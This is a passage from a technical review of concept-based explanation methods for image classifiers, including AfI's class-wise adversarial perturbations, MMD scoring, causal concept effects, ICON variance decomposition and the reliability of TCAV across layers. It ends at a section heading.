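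*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) applies this idea to concept explanations with a method called PCX. It summarises a network's behaviour with prototypes, which are example predictions that each represent a typical strategy. PCX works on a network that is already trained, unlike some other methods, whose prototypes are typical parts of an image, such as a beak, and whose classifier has to be built around them. It also compares a new prediction with a prototype concept by concept, so the user can see what they share and where they differ. For network B, one prototype might be a close-up in which only the stripes matter, and a photograph in which the background mattered most would stand out as unusual.

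Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, take a similar approach to the input variables of a predictive model. Their method, R-LOCO, has four steps:

- For each case and each variable, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes when a model has to do without that variable.
- It puts these losses in a list, so that each case becomes a point in a space of importance scores.
- It groups cases that are close together in this space, for instance with k-means.
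- It averages the importance scores within each group and uses the result to explain the group's members.

A new case joins the group whose members it most resembles in its original variables. Importance should vary little within a group, so that the average describes each member well. In the example with sensitivities of +1 and −1, two groups with averages of +1 and −1 would achieve this perfectly.

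Amoukou and Brunel developed R-LOCO partly because explanations of single predictions can contain hidden averages of their own. They give the example of a model that uses one formula when a certain variable is negative and another when it is positive. For a case where the first formula applies, the usual Shapley values can still give credit to variables that appear only in the second. This happens because the calculation also considers what the model would do if the switching variable were unknown, and averages over both formulas. If the two formulas are equally likely, a variable *x* with a weight of 4 in the unused formula receives

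½ × ½ × 4 × (*x* − its mean)

One factor of one half is the chance that the unused formula applies, and the other is the share of orderings in which *x* comes before the switching variable. If *x* is 1 above its mean, its Shapley value is 1, even though changing it slightly would not affect the prediction. The example matters for image classifiers because a ReLU network also uses different linear formulas for different inputs.

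R-LOCO would need changes to explain concepts in images. It measures a variable's importance by fitting a second model without it, whereas concept attribution explains one existing network. Concept contributions could replace the losses that R-LOCO uses. Comparing pixels would be a poor way to assign new photographs to groups, so the method would probably have to compare activations instead.

Grouping also has drawbacks. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means returns that many even if the differences between them are noise. Dividing 100 photographs into five equal groups makes the random error of each group's average about 2.2 times as large as that of the whole-class average, if the photographs vary as much within groups as across the class. All the groups also share the same concept vectors, so to see how much an error in the "striped"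 vector matters, the researcher has to retrain that CAV on new pictures and check whether the same groups appear.

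## Can importance for a whole class be learned directly?

Wu and colleagues learn one change that affects every photograph of a class and measure which features it disrupts, rather than scoring each photograph separately and summarising the results. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), replaces the gradient in the first stage of concept attribution and the projection in the second.

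### One perturbation for all the zebras

AfI builds on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, that make a network misclassify it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one perturbation can fool a network on most natural images. A perturbation can also target one class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) calculated such perturbations directly from a network's weights and fooled ImageNet classifiers 34–51% of the time.

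Wu and colleagues learn their perturbation, δ, from a class's training images. They want the δ with the smallest *D*(δ), the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, that meets these conditions for every image *xᵢ*:

- class(*xᵢ* − δ) ≠ zebra
- class(*t*(*xᵢ* − δ)) ≠ zebra
- class(*t*(*xᵢ*)) = class(*xᵢ*) = zebra
- *xᵢ* − δ is still a valid image

The function *t* adds a little random noise and rotates the picture by up to 5 degrees. The second condition therefore requires the perturbation to keep working on noisy, rotated copies. The third ensures that noise and rotation alone do not change the prediction.

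This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so AfI minimises a simpler quantity step by step:

(1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* [*Z*(*xᵢ* − δ) + *Z*(*t*(*xᵢ* − δ))] + λ*D*(δ)

Here *Z* is the zebra logit, *N* is the number of images and λ sets the penalty on large perturbations. The search stops when all the conditions hold or after a fixed number of steps. The search uses gradients to find δ, but the importance scores come from actual changes in the activations, so they do not rely on the network being linear.

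The method is based on the idea that a network classifies a picture as a zebra because zebra features are more prominent in it than those of other classes. If a minimal change stops the network from doing so, it must have made the zebra features less prominent relative to those of other classes, but not necessarily weaker. For example, if the zebra logit is 10 and the horse logit is 8, raising the horse logit to 11 changes the prediction but leaves the zebra features intact. The simpler formula largely avoids this problem because it rewards only a lower zebra logit.

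### From drops in activation to a meta-detector

The importance of unit *j* is its average drop in activation when the perturbation is applied:

*sⱼ* = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* [*aⱼ*(*xᵢ*) − *aⱼ*(*xᵢ* − δ)]

AfI replaces negative scores with zero, then adds up the scores in each channel *k* to give the channel a weight:

*wₖ* = (1/*B*) Σ max(*sⱼ*, 0), summed over the units *j* in channel *k*

The constant *B* keeps the weights between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the layer's feature maps *Aₖ* is what Wu and colleagues call a meta-detector for the class:

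*M*(*x*) = Σ*ₖ* *wₖAₖ*(*x*)

Suppose a layer has two channels with two positions each. The average drops are 3 and 1 in the first channel, and 1 and −4 in the second. After AfI sets the −4 to zero, the channels total 4 and 1, and dividing by 5 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The second channel gets a positive weight even though the perturbation raised its total activation by 3, because AfI removes negative scores before adding up the positions. A channel in which activation only moves from one position to another would also look important.

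### Maximum mean discrepancy

To score "striped", Wu and colleagues run the zebra meta-detector on striped pictures and on a fixed benchmark set of random pictures. They consider the concept more important the more the detector's outputs differ between the two sets.

They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest gap between two averages:

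MMD = maximum over *u* of [mean of *u*(*p*) − mean of *u*(*q*)]

Here *p* stands for the outputs on striped pictures and *q* for those on benchmark pictures, while *u* is any function from a chosen family. With a suitable family, the definition reduces to a formula that needs only a kernel *k*, a measure of how close two outputs are:

MMD² = mean of *k*(*p*, *p*′) − 2 × mean of *k*(*p*, *q*) + mean of *k*(*q*, *q*′)

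The first and last terms measure similarity within each set, and the middle term measures similarity between the two sets. Gretton and colleagues show that for some kernels, including the common Gaussian one, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers and the kernel is exp(−distance²). If every striped picture gives 1 and every benchmark picture gives 0, then MMD² = 1 − 2 × 0.37 + 1 ≈ 1.26. If half the striped pictures give 0 and half give 2, while every benchmark picture gives 1, the means are equal but MMD² is about 0.77. MMD can therefore detect differences that comparing means would miss.

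AfI adds up the MMD values from all the middle layers and normalises the totals. The results have no natural unit, so they are most useful for comparing the concepts in a test.

This stage is closer to the usual projection than it seems. If the kernel is a simple product and the meta-detector's output is averaged over positions, then

MMD = |*w* · (mean striped activation − mean benchmark activation)|

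The bracket contains the pattern CAV before scaling to unit length, so AfI again projects feature importance onto a concept vector. The main difference is the absolute value, which removes the sign. If the meta-detector averages 0.5 on benchmark pictures, 0.9 on striped ones and 0.1 on pictures of empty sky, "striped" and "sky" get the same score. Other kernels have the same problem, because swapping the two sets never changes MMD. Reporting whether each concept raises or lowers the meta-detector's average output would help.

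### Tests on 100 classes

Wu and colleagues learned a perturbation for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in three networks. The table shows the average accuracy before and after they applied the perturbation to the images used for learning, to new images of the same class, and to new images of the other 99 classes.

| Network | Learning images | New images, same class | New images, other classes |
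|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.56 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.81 → 0.09 | 0.75 → 0.26 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| VGG-16 | 0.81 → 0.10 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.74 → 0.50 |

The perturbations generalise well to new images of their class, which supports the idea that they disrupt shared features. Wu and colleagues found the explanations fairly accurate whenever the perturbations had a high success rate, even if they didn't fool the network on every image. This may be because a class-level explanation should give less weight to unusual images, such as trees without leaves.

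But the perturbations are only partly specific, since they reduce accuracy on other classes by 36–40% as much as on the intended class. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar classes, such as two species of shark, share important features. That probably explains some of the loss, but most of 100 random classes are not similar to each other, so the perturbations may also impair classification in general. Subtracting each unit's average drop on images of other classes would help separate the two effects.

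To test the feature scores, Wu and colleagues trained small "student" networks to tell each class from the others using only the meta-detectors' outputs. Each student had layers of 32, 16 and 2 units, and half of its pictures showed the class, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For comparison, they built meta-detectors from gradients averaged over the class, the first stage of TCAV. They also tested AfI without the noisy, rotated copies.

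| Network | Averaged gradients | AfI without copies | Full AfI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 0.868 | 0.947 |

Full AfI is clearly the best, but most of its advantage comes from using noisy, rotated copies. Without them, AfI is barely better than averaged gradients for ResNet-50. The gradients were averaged without these copies, so a fairer comparison would use them for both methods.

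The test also measures how well the selected features distinguish a class, not whether the network relies on them. Weighting each channel by how much more active it is on zebra pictures than on others might produce an excellent student without using any information about how the network uses the channel. Wu and colleagues did not include this control. They suggest that GoogLeNet's students did best because GoogLeNet uses more consistent combinations of features within each class. But GoogLeNet's perturbations generalised least well to new images, which suggests the opposite.

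### Tests on concepts

Wu and colleagues next grouped similar image segments into concepts, as ACE does, and ranked them by AfI score. Adding the top five concepts to a blank image restored more than 74% of each network's original accuracy, and removing them from photographs eliminated more than 45% of it. Both effects were larger than with TCAV's ranking or a random order. However, Ghorbani and colleagues had reported stronger effects with TCAV's ranking in their tests of ACE, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.

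Wu and colleagues also used the meta-detector to visualise how the network represents a class. Starting from the first layer where the class becomes recognisable, they generated images that activate the meta-detector as strongly as possible. The images for "tarantula" showed the spider's texture, and those from ResNet-50 matched the colours of real photographs better than those from the other networks. Because a person chose the layer by eye, the images are more illustrations than tests.

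Finally, they scored textures, genders and races for three classes in ResNet-50, averaging over 100 runs. Banded texture was important for zebras, women were more strongly connected than men to "apron", and pictures of Asian people had a relatively strong connection to "ping-pong ball". These findings agree with those of Kim and colleagues, which is some evidence that the associations are real, because the two methods have different first stages.

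It is weaker evidence that they affect predictions. If many apron photographs in the training set show women, the perturbation may weaken features such as long hair, and a meta-detector built from these features will respond to pictures of women. AfI does not change the gender of a person in a photograph to see whether the apron score changes, so it cannot measure the concept's causal effect.

### Does the perturbation find the features that matter?

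AfI still averages over images, because *sⱼ* is a mean. The same perturbation can raise a unit's activation on some images and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel.

AfI also cannot reliably distinguish a network that uses stripes and manes in every photograph from one that uses stripes in close-ups and manes in distant views. A shared perturbation has to suppress both features to change every prediction in either network, so the average drops may be the same.

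AfI does have an advantage over removing concepts one at a time when either of two features is enough for the network, because the perturbation has to suppress both and both get a positive score. But when the network needs both features, suppressing one is enough, and the penalty on large perturbations favours whichever is easier to suppress. The other feature can then score zero even though it is just as necessary.

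A large drop in activation may also have little effect on the prediction. Suppose one unit's activation falls by 4 but has no effect on the zebra logit, while another's falls by 0.5 and has a weight of 10. The second unit causes the whole 5-point fall in the logit, but AfI scores the units 4 and 0.5. Integrated gradients, with the perturbed activations as the baseline, would give the correct contributions of 0 and 5.

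Discarding negative scores removes evidence against the class. A perturbation can lower the zebra logit by activating features that count against "zebra", such as a saddle, and AfI sets their scores to zero. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show that real attacks suppress some features and activate others. When they altered a picture of a ski resort so that a network classified it as a bedroom, the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were important to the original class or the target class. This supports AfI's premise that attacks affect important features, but AfI keeps only the decreases.

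These attacks were designed for single images and aimed at a chosen wrong class, so they tend to strengthen that class's features. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that when an attack made a classifier label a badger as a computer, most of the changes to the image mainly raised the computer score. AfI has no target class, and in the examples Wu and colleagues show, the perturbed images of a class do not all receive the same wrong label.

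Even without a target class, a shared perturbation can add features of its own. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared the logits for a perturbed image with those for the image and the perturbation separately. For universal perturbations, the perturbed image's logits resembled those of the perturbation more than those of the original image, although the difference was smaller without a target class. If the perturbation dominates the image in this way, many units may become less active whether or not they matter to the class.

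### Fragile features

Wu and colleagues use the noisy, rotated copies because a perturbation might otherwise disrupt fragile filters that have little to do with the class's essential features. The copies are a mild safeguard, since the noise changes each pixel by at most 2% of its range. A filter may withstand that noise and still be easily disrupted by a perturbation designed to do so.

Using one perturbation for many images itself gives some protection against exploiting non-robust features, which help to predict the class but which a tiny change can reverse. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured how much perturbations exploit these features. They added to each picture a perturbation towards a random class, labelled the picture as that class, and trained a new network on the results, so only the perturbations connected the pictures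 to their labels. On unmodified pictures from ten classes, the new network was 74.5% accurate when each training picture had its own perturbation, but 23.2% accurate when the perturbations were universal. Perturbations learned from a single ImageNet class, the closest case to AfI, gave 27.1%.

Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while individual perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues studied only perturbations with a target class, so the figures may differ for AfI.

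However, an ordinary classifier may well rely on fragile features, since the accuracy of 74.5% shows that they carry a lot of useful information. A method that avoids them may give an explanation that makes more sense to people but omits part of what the network uses.

### Other ways to explain a class directly

Independent tests of AfI are hard to find. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022 review, describes the method but does not retest it. It also classifies AfI as producing a separate concept vector for each image, although the published scores are class averages. The original experiments compare AfI mainly with averaged gradients, not with alternatives such as integrated gradients or the other importance measures that Fel and colleagues bring together. More recent methods, including *Visual-TCAV*, still explain classes by averaging scores for individual images.

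A more direct way to find the features that matter to a class is to switch units off. Wu and colleagues reject this approach because units work together and there are too many combinations to test, but Bau and colleagues got good results by removing units one at a time and ranking them by the loss of accuracy. Their VGG-16 scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the top 20 of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer for "ski resort" reduced this to 53.5%, where chance is 50%, and keeping only those 20 gave 77.7%. Across 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the others reduced it by only 3.6 points.

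Unlike AfI's scores, this ranking measures each unit's effect on the network's decisions. It can miss features that substitute for each other, and an activation of zero may be unnatural for some units. But it would be a useful standard for AfI, because we could test whether removing the units with the highest AfI scores harms performance on the class as much as removing the units ranked highest here.

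Other researchers use class-wide perturbations to show what a network has learned rather than to score its features. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) learned perturbations that make a network mistake one class for another, while explicitly limiting their effect on other classes. A similar limit might make AfI's perturbations more specific. In a variant meant for explanation, Akhtar and colleagues refined the perturbation until it showed visual features that the network associates with the target class. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) also looks for class-wide patterns, some covering only 5% of the picture. A person still has to interpret the results of both methods.

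Class-level importance can also be built into a model. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert a trained network's activations into concept values and pass them to a single linear layer. Each weight in that layer is the global importance of one concept for one class, so there are no image scores to average. People can correct the model's mistakes by changing a weight, which affects the whole class. However, the weights describe the new linear layer, and the original network may have used the same concepts differently.

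## Does a high score mean that the model uses the concept?

A concept can score highly even if the network ignores it. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bicycle classifier whose training photographs often show cars and bicycles together. The classifier may learn to recognise bicycles without using the cars, so that editing the cars out doesn't change its output. "Car" can still get a high score for the class "bicycle", because the car pictures that define the concept often contain bicycles too.

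### How one concept borrows another's score

Suppose that bicycles appear in 70% of the car pictures and 20% of the comparison pictures. If cars and bicycles each shift the activations by a fixed amount, the difference of means is

*v*(measured) = *v*(car) + (0.7 − 0.2) × *v*(bicycle)

As in the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the second term distorts the score. Even if the classifier ignores cars, "car" receives half of the sensitivity to "bicycle". The effect on the TCAV score is larger, because that score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If every photograph has a positive sensitivity to "bicycle", "car" gets a TCAV score of 1, even if bicycles are only slightly more common in the car pictures than in the others. Using the same proportion of bicycles in both sets removes the extra term.

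Even with balanced examples, two concept vectors can overlap, as those for "striped" and "zigzag" did earlier. This isn't always an error. If adding a car to a picture moves the activations partly towards "bicycle", it also raises the bicycle score, and the classifier does use cars to some extent. The overlap is misleading when it comes only from the example pictures or the weights of the concept classifier.

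Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, created such an association on purpose. They generated pictures of simple shapes in various colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, all combinations were equally common. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also have other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

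For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" also scored highly. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so probably did not rely on red. But perfect accuracy only shows that the network did not need red. Every red shape in its training data was a triangle, so the network may have learned to treat red as extra evidence of a triangle. Recolouring the shapes and measuring the change in the class score would show whether it did.

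Concepts that exclude each other often had vectors pointing in partly opposite directions. The vector for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". "Red" can then score highly for a class just because blue is evidence against that class.

One remedy is to force the vectors apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use photographs of celebrities in which beards and neckties often appear together. They train all the concept vectors at once and add a penalty for overlap:

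penalty = α‖*CᵀC* − *I*‖²

The columns of *C* are again the concept vectors, scaled to unit length, and *I* is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero if every pair of vectors is at right angles. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were nearly at right angles and still separated pictures with and without each concept almost as well as before. This helps with image editing, where adding a necktie might otherwise add a moustache. It is riskier for measuring importance, because the penalty pushes the vectors apart even if the network responds to beards and neckties in similar ways, and the scores could then hide a real effect.

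### When layers disagree

The same concept can also appear to help a class at one layer and harm it at another. In the shapes data, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers could identify the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but to have no effect at earlier layers.

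To find out how common this is, they calculated a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above chance − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the scores for the shapes and 14% of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning that the effect in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction to the rest.

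Some disagreement is unavoidable. Let *F* be the part of the network that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one. Adding *v*₁ at the first layer is equivalent to adding *v*₂ at the second only if

*F*(*a* + *v*₁) = *F*(*a*) + *v*₂

for every photograph. A single ReLU is enough to break this rule. If *v*₁ raises a unit's input by 1, its output doesn't change when the input starts at −2 but rises by 1 when it starts at 1, so no fixed *v*₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation holds only if *F* is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁, which is unlikely in practice. For "striped" in ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to satisfy the equation left an error. TCAV scores from two layers therefore measure the effects of two different changes.

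He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by combining a concept's CAVs from all layers into one and converting the result back into a vector for each layer. They train the combination to reduce the variance of the TCAV scores between layers, so the resulting agreement is not evidence that the scores are correct.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) uses the penultimate layer, just before the logits, as a proxy for nearby layers. Sensitivity in this layer is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 if the class weights have a positive dot product with the concept vector and 0 otherwise. Calculating the score takes only this dot product, with no need to run the network on the class's photographs. In the paper's tests, this reduced total computing time by 13–32%.

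Aslam and colleagues measured how well the proxy works as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores. With pattern CAVs, this agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 comparisons across three CNNs, four image datasets and five late layers of each network. The exceptions are hard to predict. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, agreement fell from 1.00 in the nearest layer to 0.24 in the furthest. For a DenseNet trained on faces, it was 0.20 in the nearest layer but almost 1 in the next layer back. Support vector machines gave better agreement for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the researchers recommend them in such cases.

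Agreement between layers doesn't show that a score is right, because the layers can share an error. If some of the car pictures contain bicycles, the bicycles affect the "car" vector at every layer. A score that can only be 0 or 1 also turns even the slightest overlap into a definite answer. Aslam and colleagues checked their scores for neckties in networks that detect blond hair. More than 99% of the blond people in the data wear no necktie, so they expected "necktie" to support "not blond", and the scores matched that expectation. But the correlation only means that the networks could have used neckties as a shortcut. The researchers did not edit the neckties out of the images to test whether the networks relied on them.

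### Position, and a melanoma classifier

A CAV can also represent a concept in only one part of the image, because a flattened CAV has separate weights for each position in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the norm of the channel weights at each position. The positions with the largest norms contribute most to the sensitivity. When all the example stripes were on one side of the image, the weights were large mainly on that side.

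They used this to test whether position matters to a network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs made from stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those made from stripes on the right often scored no better than random ones. A researcher who happened to collect examples with stripes on the right could therefore have concluded that stripes do not matter to this class.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that the similarities between related concept vectors make sense, and mapping each vector's weights by position. They tried these checks on a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, using 12 medical concepts and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

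The concept classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison pictures, and 60–75% accurate with pictures in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent. The researchers conclude that neither set of medical TCAV scores can be trusted, although both looked convincing. The scores were mostly consistent across layers, and irregular features, which doctors associate with cancer, scored highly for melanoma. But with the second set of comparison pictures, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept's vector. The researchers suspect this happened because the two opposite concepts shared the same comparison pictures.

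The scores for the shortcuts were also inconclusive, even though their vectors were 80–90% accurate. A ruler appeared to support "melanoma" at one layer and count against it at another, although the accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than 1%. The vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the examples improved its accuracy but barely spread the weight out.

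### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that these problems come from testing concepts one at a time. Their method considers all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, the label that the network is trained to predict. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among them in three steps:

- A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of labels and a weighted mix of units that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what they explain and repeats the search on the remainder.
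- Within each mix, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights. The top label gets credit for all the variance it can explain, the second for what it can add, and so on.
- ICON adds up each label's credit across the mixes. Whatever no label explains is reported as a separate share, so the shares always total 1.

Suppose a brain scan classifier encodes sex, and sex has a correlation of 0.6 with income. If income were tested alone, it would explain 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the sex signal. ICON attributes all of that signal's variance to sex and none to income.

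This rule reduces false alarms, but it can underrate a concept. If a signal is the sum of sex and income in equal parts, either one alone explains 80% of its variance, yet ICON gives 80% to whichever ranks first and only 20% to the other. Similarly, if a shortcut closely follows the outcome, ICON can give the outcome some of the shortcut's credit.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues generated pictures with 100 associated concepts, only 15 of which affected the image. They trained 90 networks and defined a concept's correct importance as the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept would cause. The error ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. At two internal layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the logit, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

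ICON has an advantage in this test because it estimates the same quantity that defines the correct answer. Probes and CAVs measure other quantities, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale. A more informative comparison is how much importance each method gave irrelevant concepts as their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6. That importance grew 8–12 times for probes and at most 1.2 times for ICON.

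The second test used a VGG16 that classifies skin conditions. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope border to some of the pictures used for the audit, though none of the network's training pictures had one. As they made the border more common in melanoma pictures, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The probe's share for it rose to as much as 12%, and the shares from two kinds of CAV stayed high. An equal division among the 18 concepts and classes would give each 5.6%.

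The result shows that ICON resists correlations in the audit data. It is weaker evidence that the border had no effect on the network. Rane and colleagues assumed this from the training data, but a network can react to something it has never seen, for instance if a dark border resembles the edge of a mole. They also trained networks with the border in 10–90% of the melanoma pictures. ICON's figure for the border at the logits rose to 43%, in line with the growing loss of accuracy when they removed the border.

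### From a share of variance to an effect on the output

A concept can account for most of a layer's variance without affecting the prediction. For example, a layer might have ten equally variable units, nine of which respond to the microscope border and one to the mole. If only the mole unit connects to the output, the border accounts for 90% of the layer's variance but has no effect on the prediction.

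ICON addresses this by tracking each concept's share of the variance through successive layers. If the network discards the border, the border's share should fall towards zero by the final logit, where the variance being divided is that of the output itself. Rane and colleagues compared a network trained without the border with one trained with it in 40% of the melanoma pictures. The border was present in the early layers of both networks, as expected, since it was visible in the pictures. The first network filtered it out several layers before the end, but in the second it kept a large share up to the logits.

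This approach helped show that a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans might be relying on sex. The share for sex grew from layer to layer until it exceeded that of every other concept. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A large share at the logit still shows only an association. It can come from an unlabelled concept that occurs together with a labelled one, and it does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the score. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following up ICON's results with other tests. A large unexplained share can indicate that the list of concepts is too short. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, age and 30 other concepts left 22% of the variance in the output unexplained. But this share also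 includes anything that the network encodes non-linearly, which ICON cannot separate from the effect of missing concepts.

### Changing the concept in the picture

The most direct test is to change the concept in the picture and measure what happens to the output. Goyal and colleagues call the average change the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE):

CaCE = mean of *p*(image with the concept) − mean of *p*(image without it)

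Here *p* is the network's predicted probability for the class. The two images in each pair should be identical except for the concept. Comparing photographs that happen to contain cars with others that don't would not work, because they also differ in other ways.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on data where they could make exact pairs. One set of networks classified bars as horizontal or vertical, with colour as the concept. Another set distinguished bathrooms from showers, with a pasted object as the concept. The concept was more common in one class than in the other, unlike in the earlier bars experiment.

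| Task | Concept present in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | TCAV score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score is a share of images and CaCE is a change in probability, so a TCAV score of 1.00 does not overstate a CaCE of 0.58. The clearest failure is in the first row, where "red" has a TCAV score of 0.76 although changing the colour had no effect.

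For ordinary photographs, exact pairs rarely exist, so the method needs an image generator. Goyal and colleagues train one that takes a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers, and they make each pair by changing only the concept label. The estimates in the table come from these pairs. A second version generates a counterpart to a real photograph, so it also gives a result for each image. In one example, removing a woman's glasses reduced the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40, in a network trained on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. But this version was less accurate on the simpler tasks. In the two cases with the strongest association, it found only about half of the true effect.

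The generator can also learn the association that the test is meant to remove. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect on the output and that changing a meaningless random label has almost none. Their generator for coloured digits passed both checks, with an effect of 0.152 for the class, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. Failing either check is a strong reason to doubt the estimate, though passing both doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

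CaCE is still an average, so opposite effects in different photographs can cancel out. It also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible if the concepts exclude each other.

Bjøru and colleagues relax this assumption with a causal model of how the concepts affect each other. If age affects hair colour, making a person older can also turn their hair grey. Their measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that adding a concept would produce a certain prediction for pictures that lack the concept and do not already receive that prediction. An edit that raises the class probability from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the decision would count towards CaCE but not towards this measure.

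To use this framework, the researcher needs a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn concepts into pictures. If the causal model is incomplete, the framework can give only a range of possible answers. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) uses large pretrained models to propose the causal links and edit the pictures, which saves labour but makes the result depend on those models' assumptions. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds concepts into an image generator, so users can switch them on and off. The method is meant to leave the rest of the picture unchanged while preserving correlations between features. These goals can conflict, because an edit that preserves the correlation between beards and neckties may change both.

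### Checking the concept detectors

Changing pictures can also test whether a system's concept outputs are reliable. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptSMILE* with 40 photographs of the retina. They blacked out different parts of each photograph to make 50 versions, and recorded how the outputs for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" changed. A faithful output should change more when the masking hides more of the relevant evidence.

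One study compared a medical segmentation model, which outlines structures, with a model that answers written questions about images. For the question-answering model, the correlation between masking and change was 0.58–0.71 for blood vessels and statistically significant in all four datasets. For lesions, it was 0.18–0.45 and never significant. The segmentation model had a higher correlation for lesions, 0.41–0.62, but it was significant in only two datasets.

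Harmless additions to the picture also affected the concepts differently. Adding a date barely changed the segmentation model's explanations for the optic disc, with an overlap of 0.96–0.98 out of 1. Adding a hospital logo gave an overlap of only 0.25–0.43 for blood vessels. With ten photographs per dataset, the exact figures are uncertain, but an average over all concepts would clearly hide large differences. The tests also cover only the detection of concepts. Finding out whether a diagnosis depends on the blood vessels would require altering them and recording how the diagnosis changes.

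## Do concept explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can help people in three ways. They may find it clear and recognise the concepts in it. They may get better at predicting what the network will do or spotting what it relies on. Or they may make better decisions, such as a more accurate diagnosis or a sounder judgement about whether to use the network at all. Each kind of help can occur without the next. A doctor may recognise "ruler" in an explanation without knowing when a ruler changes the network's diagnosis, or may know this and still trust the network too much.

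### Are the explanations clear?

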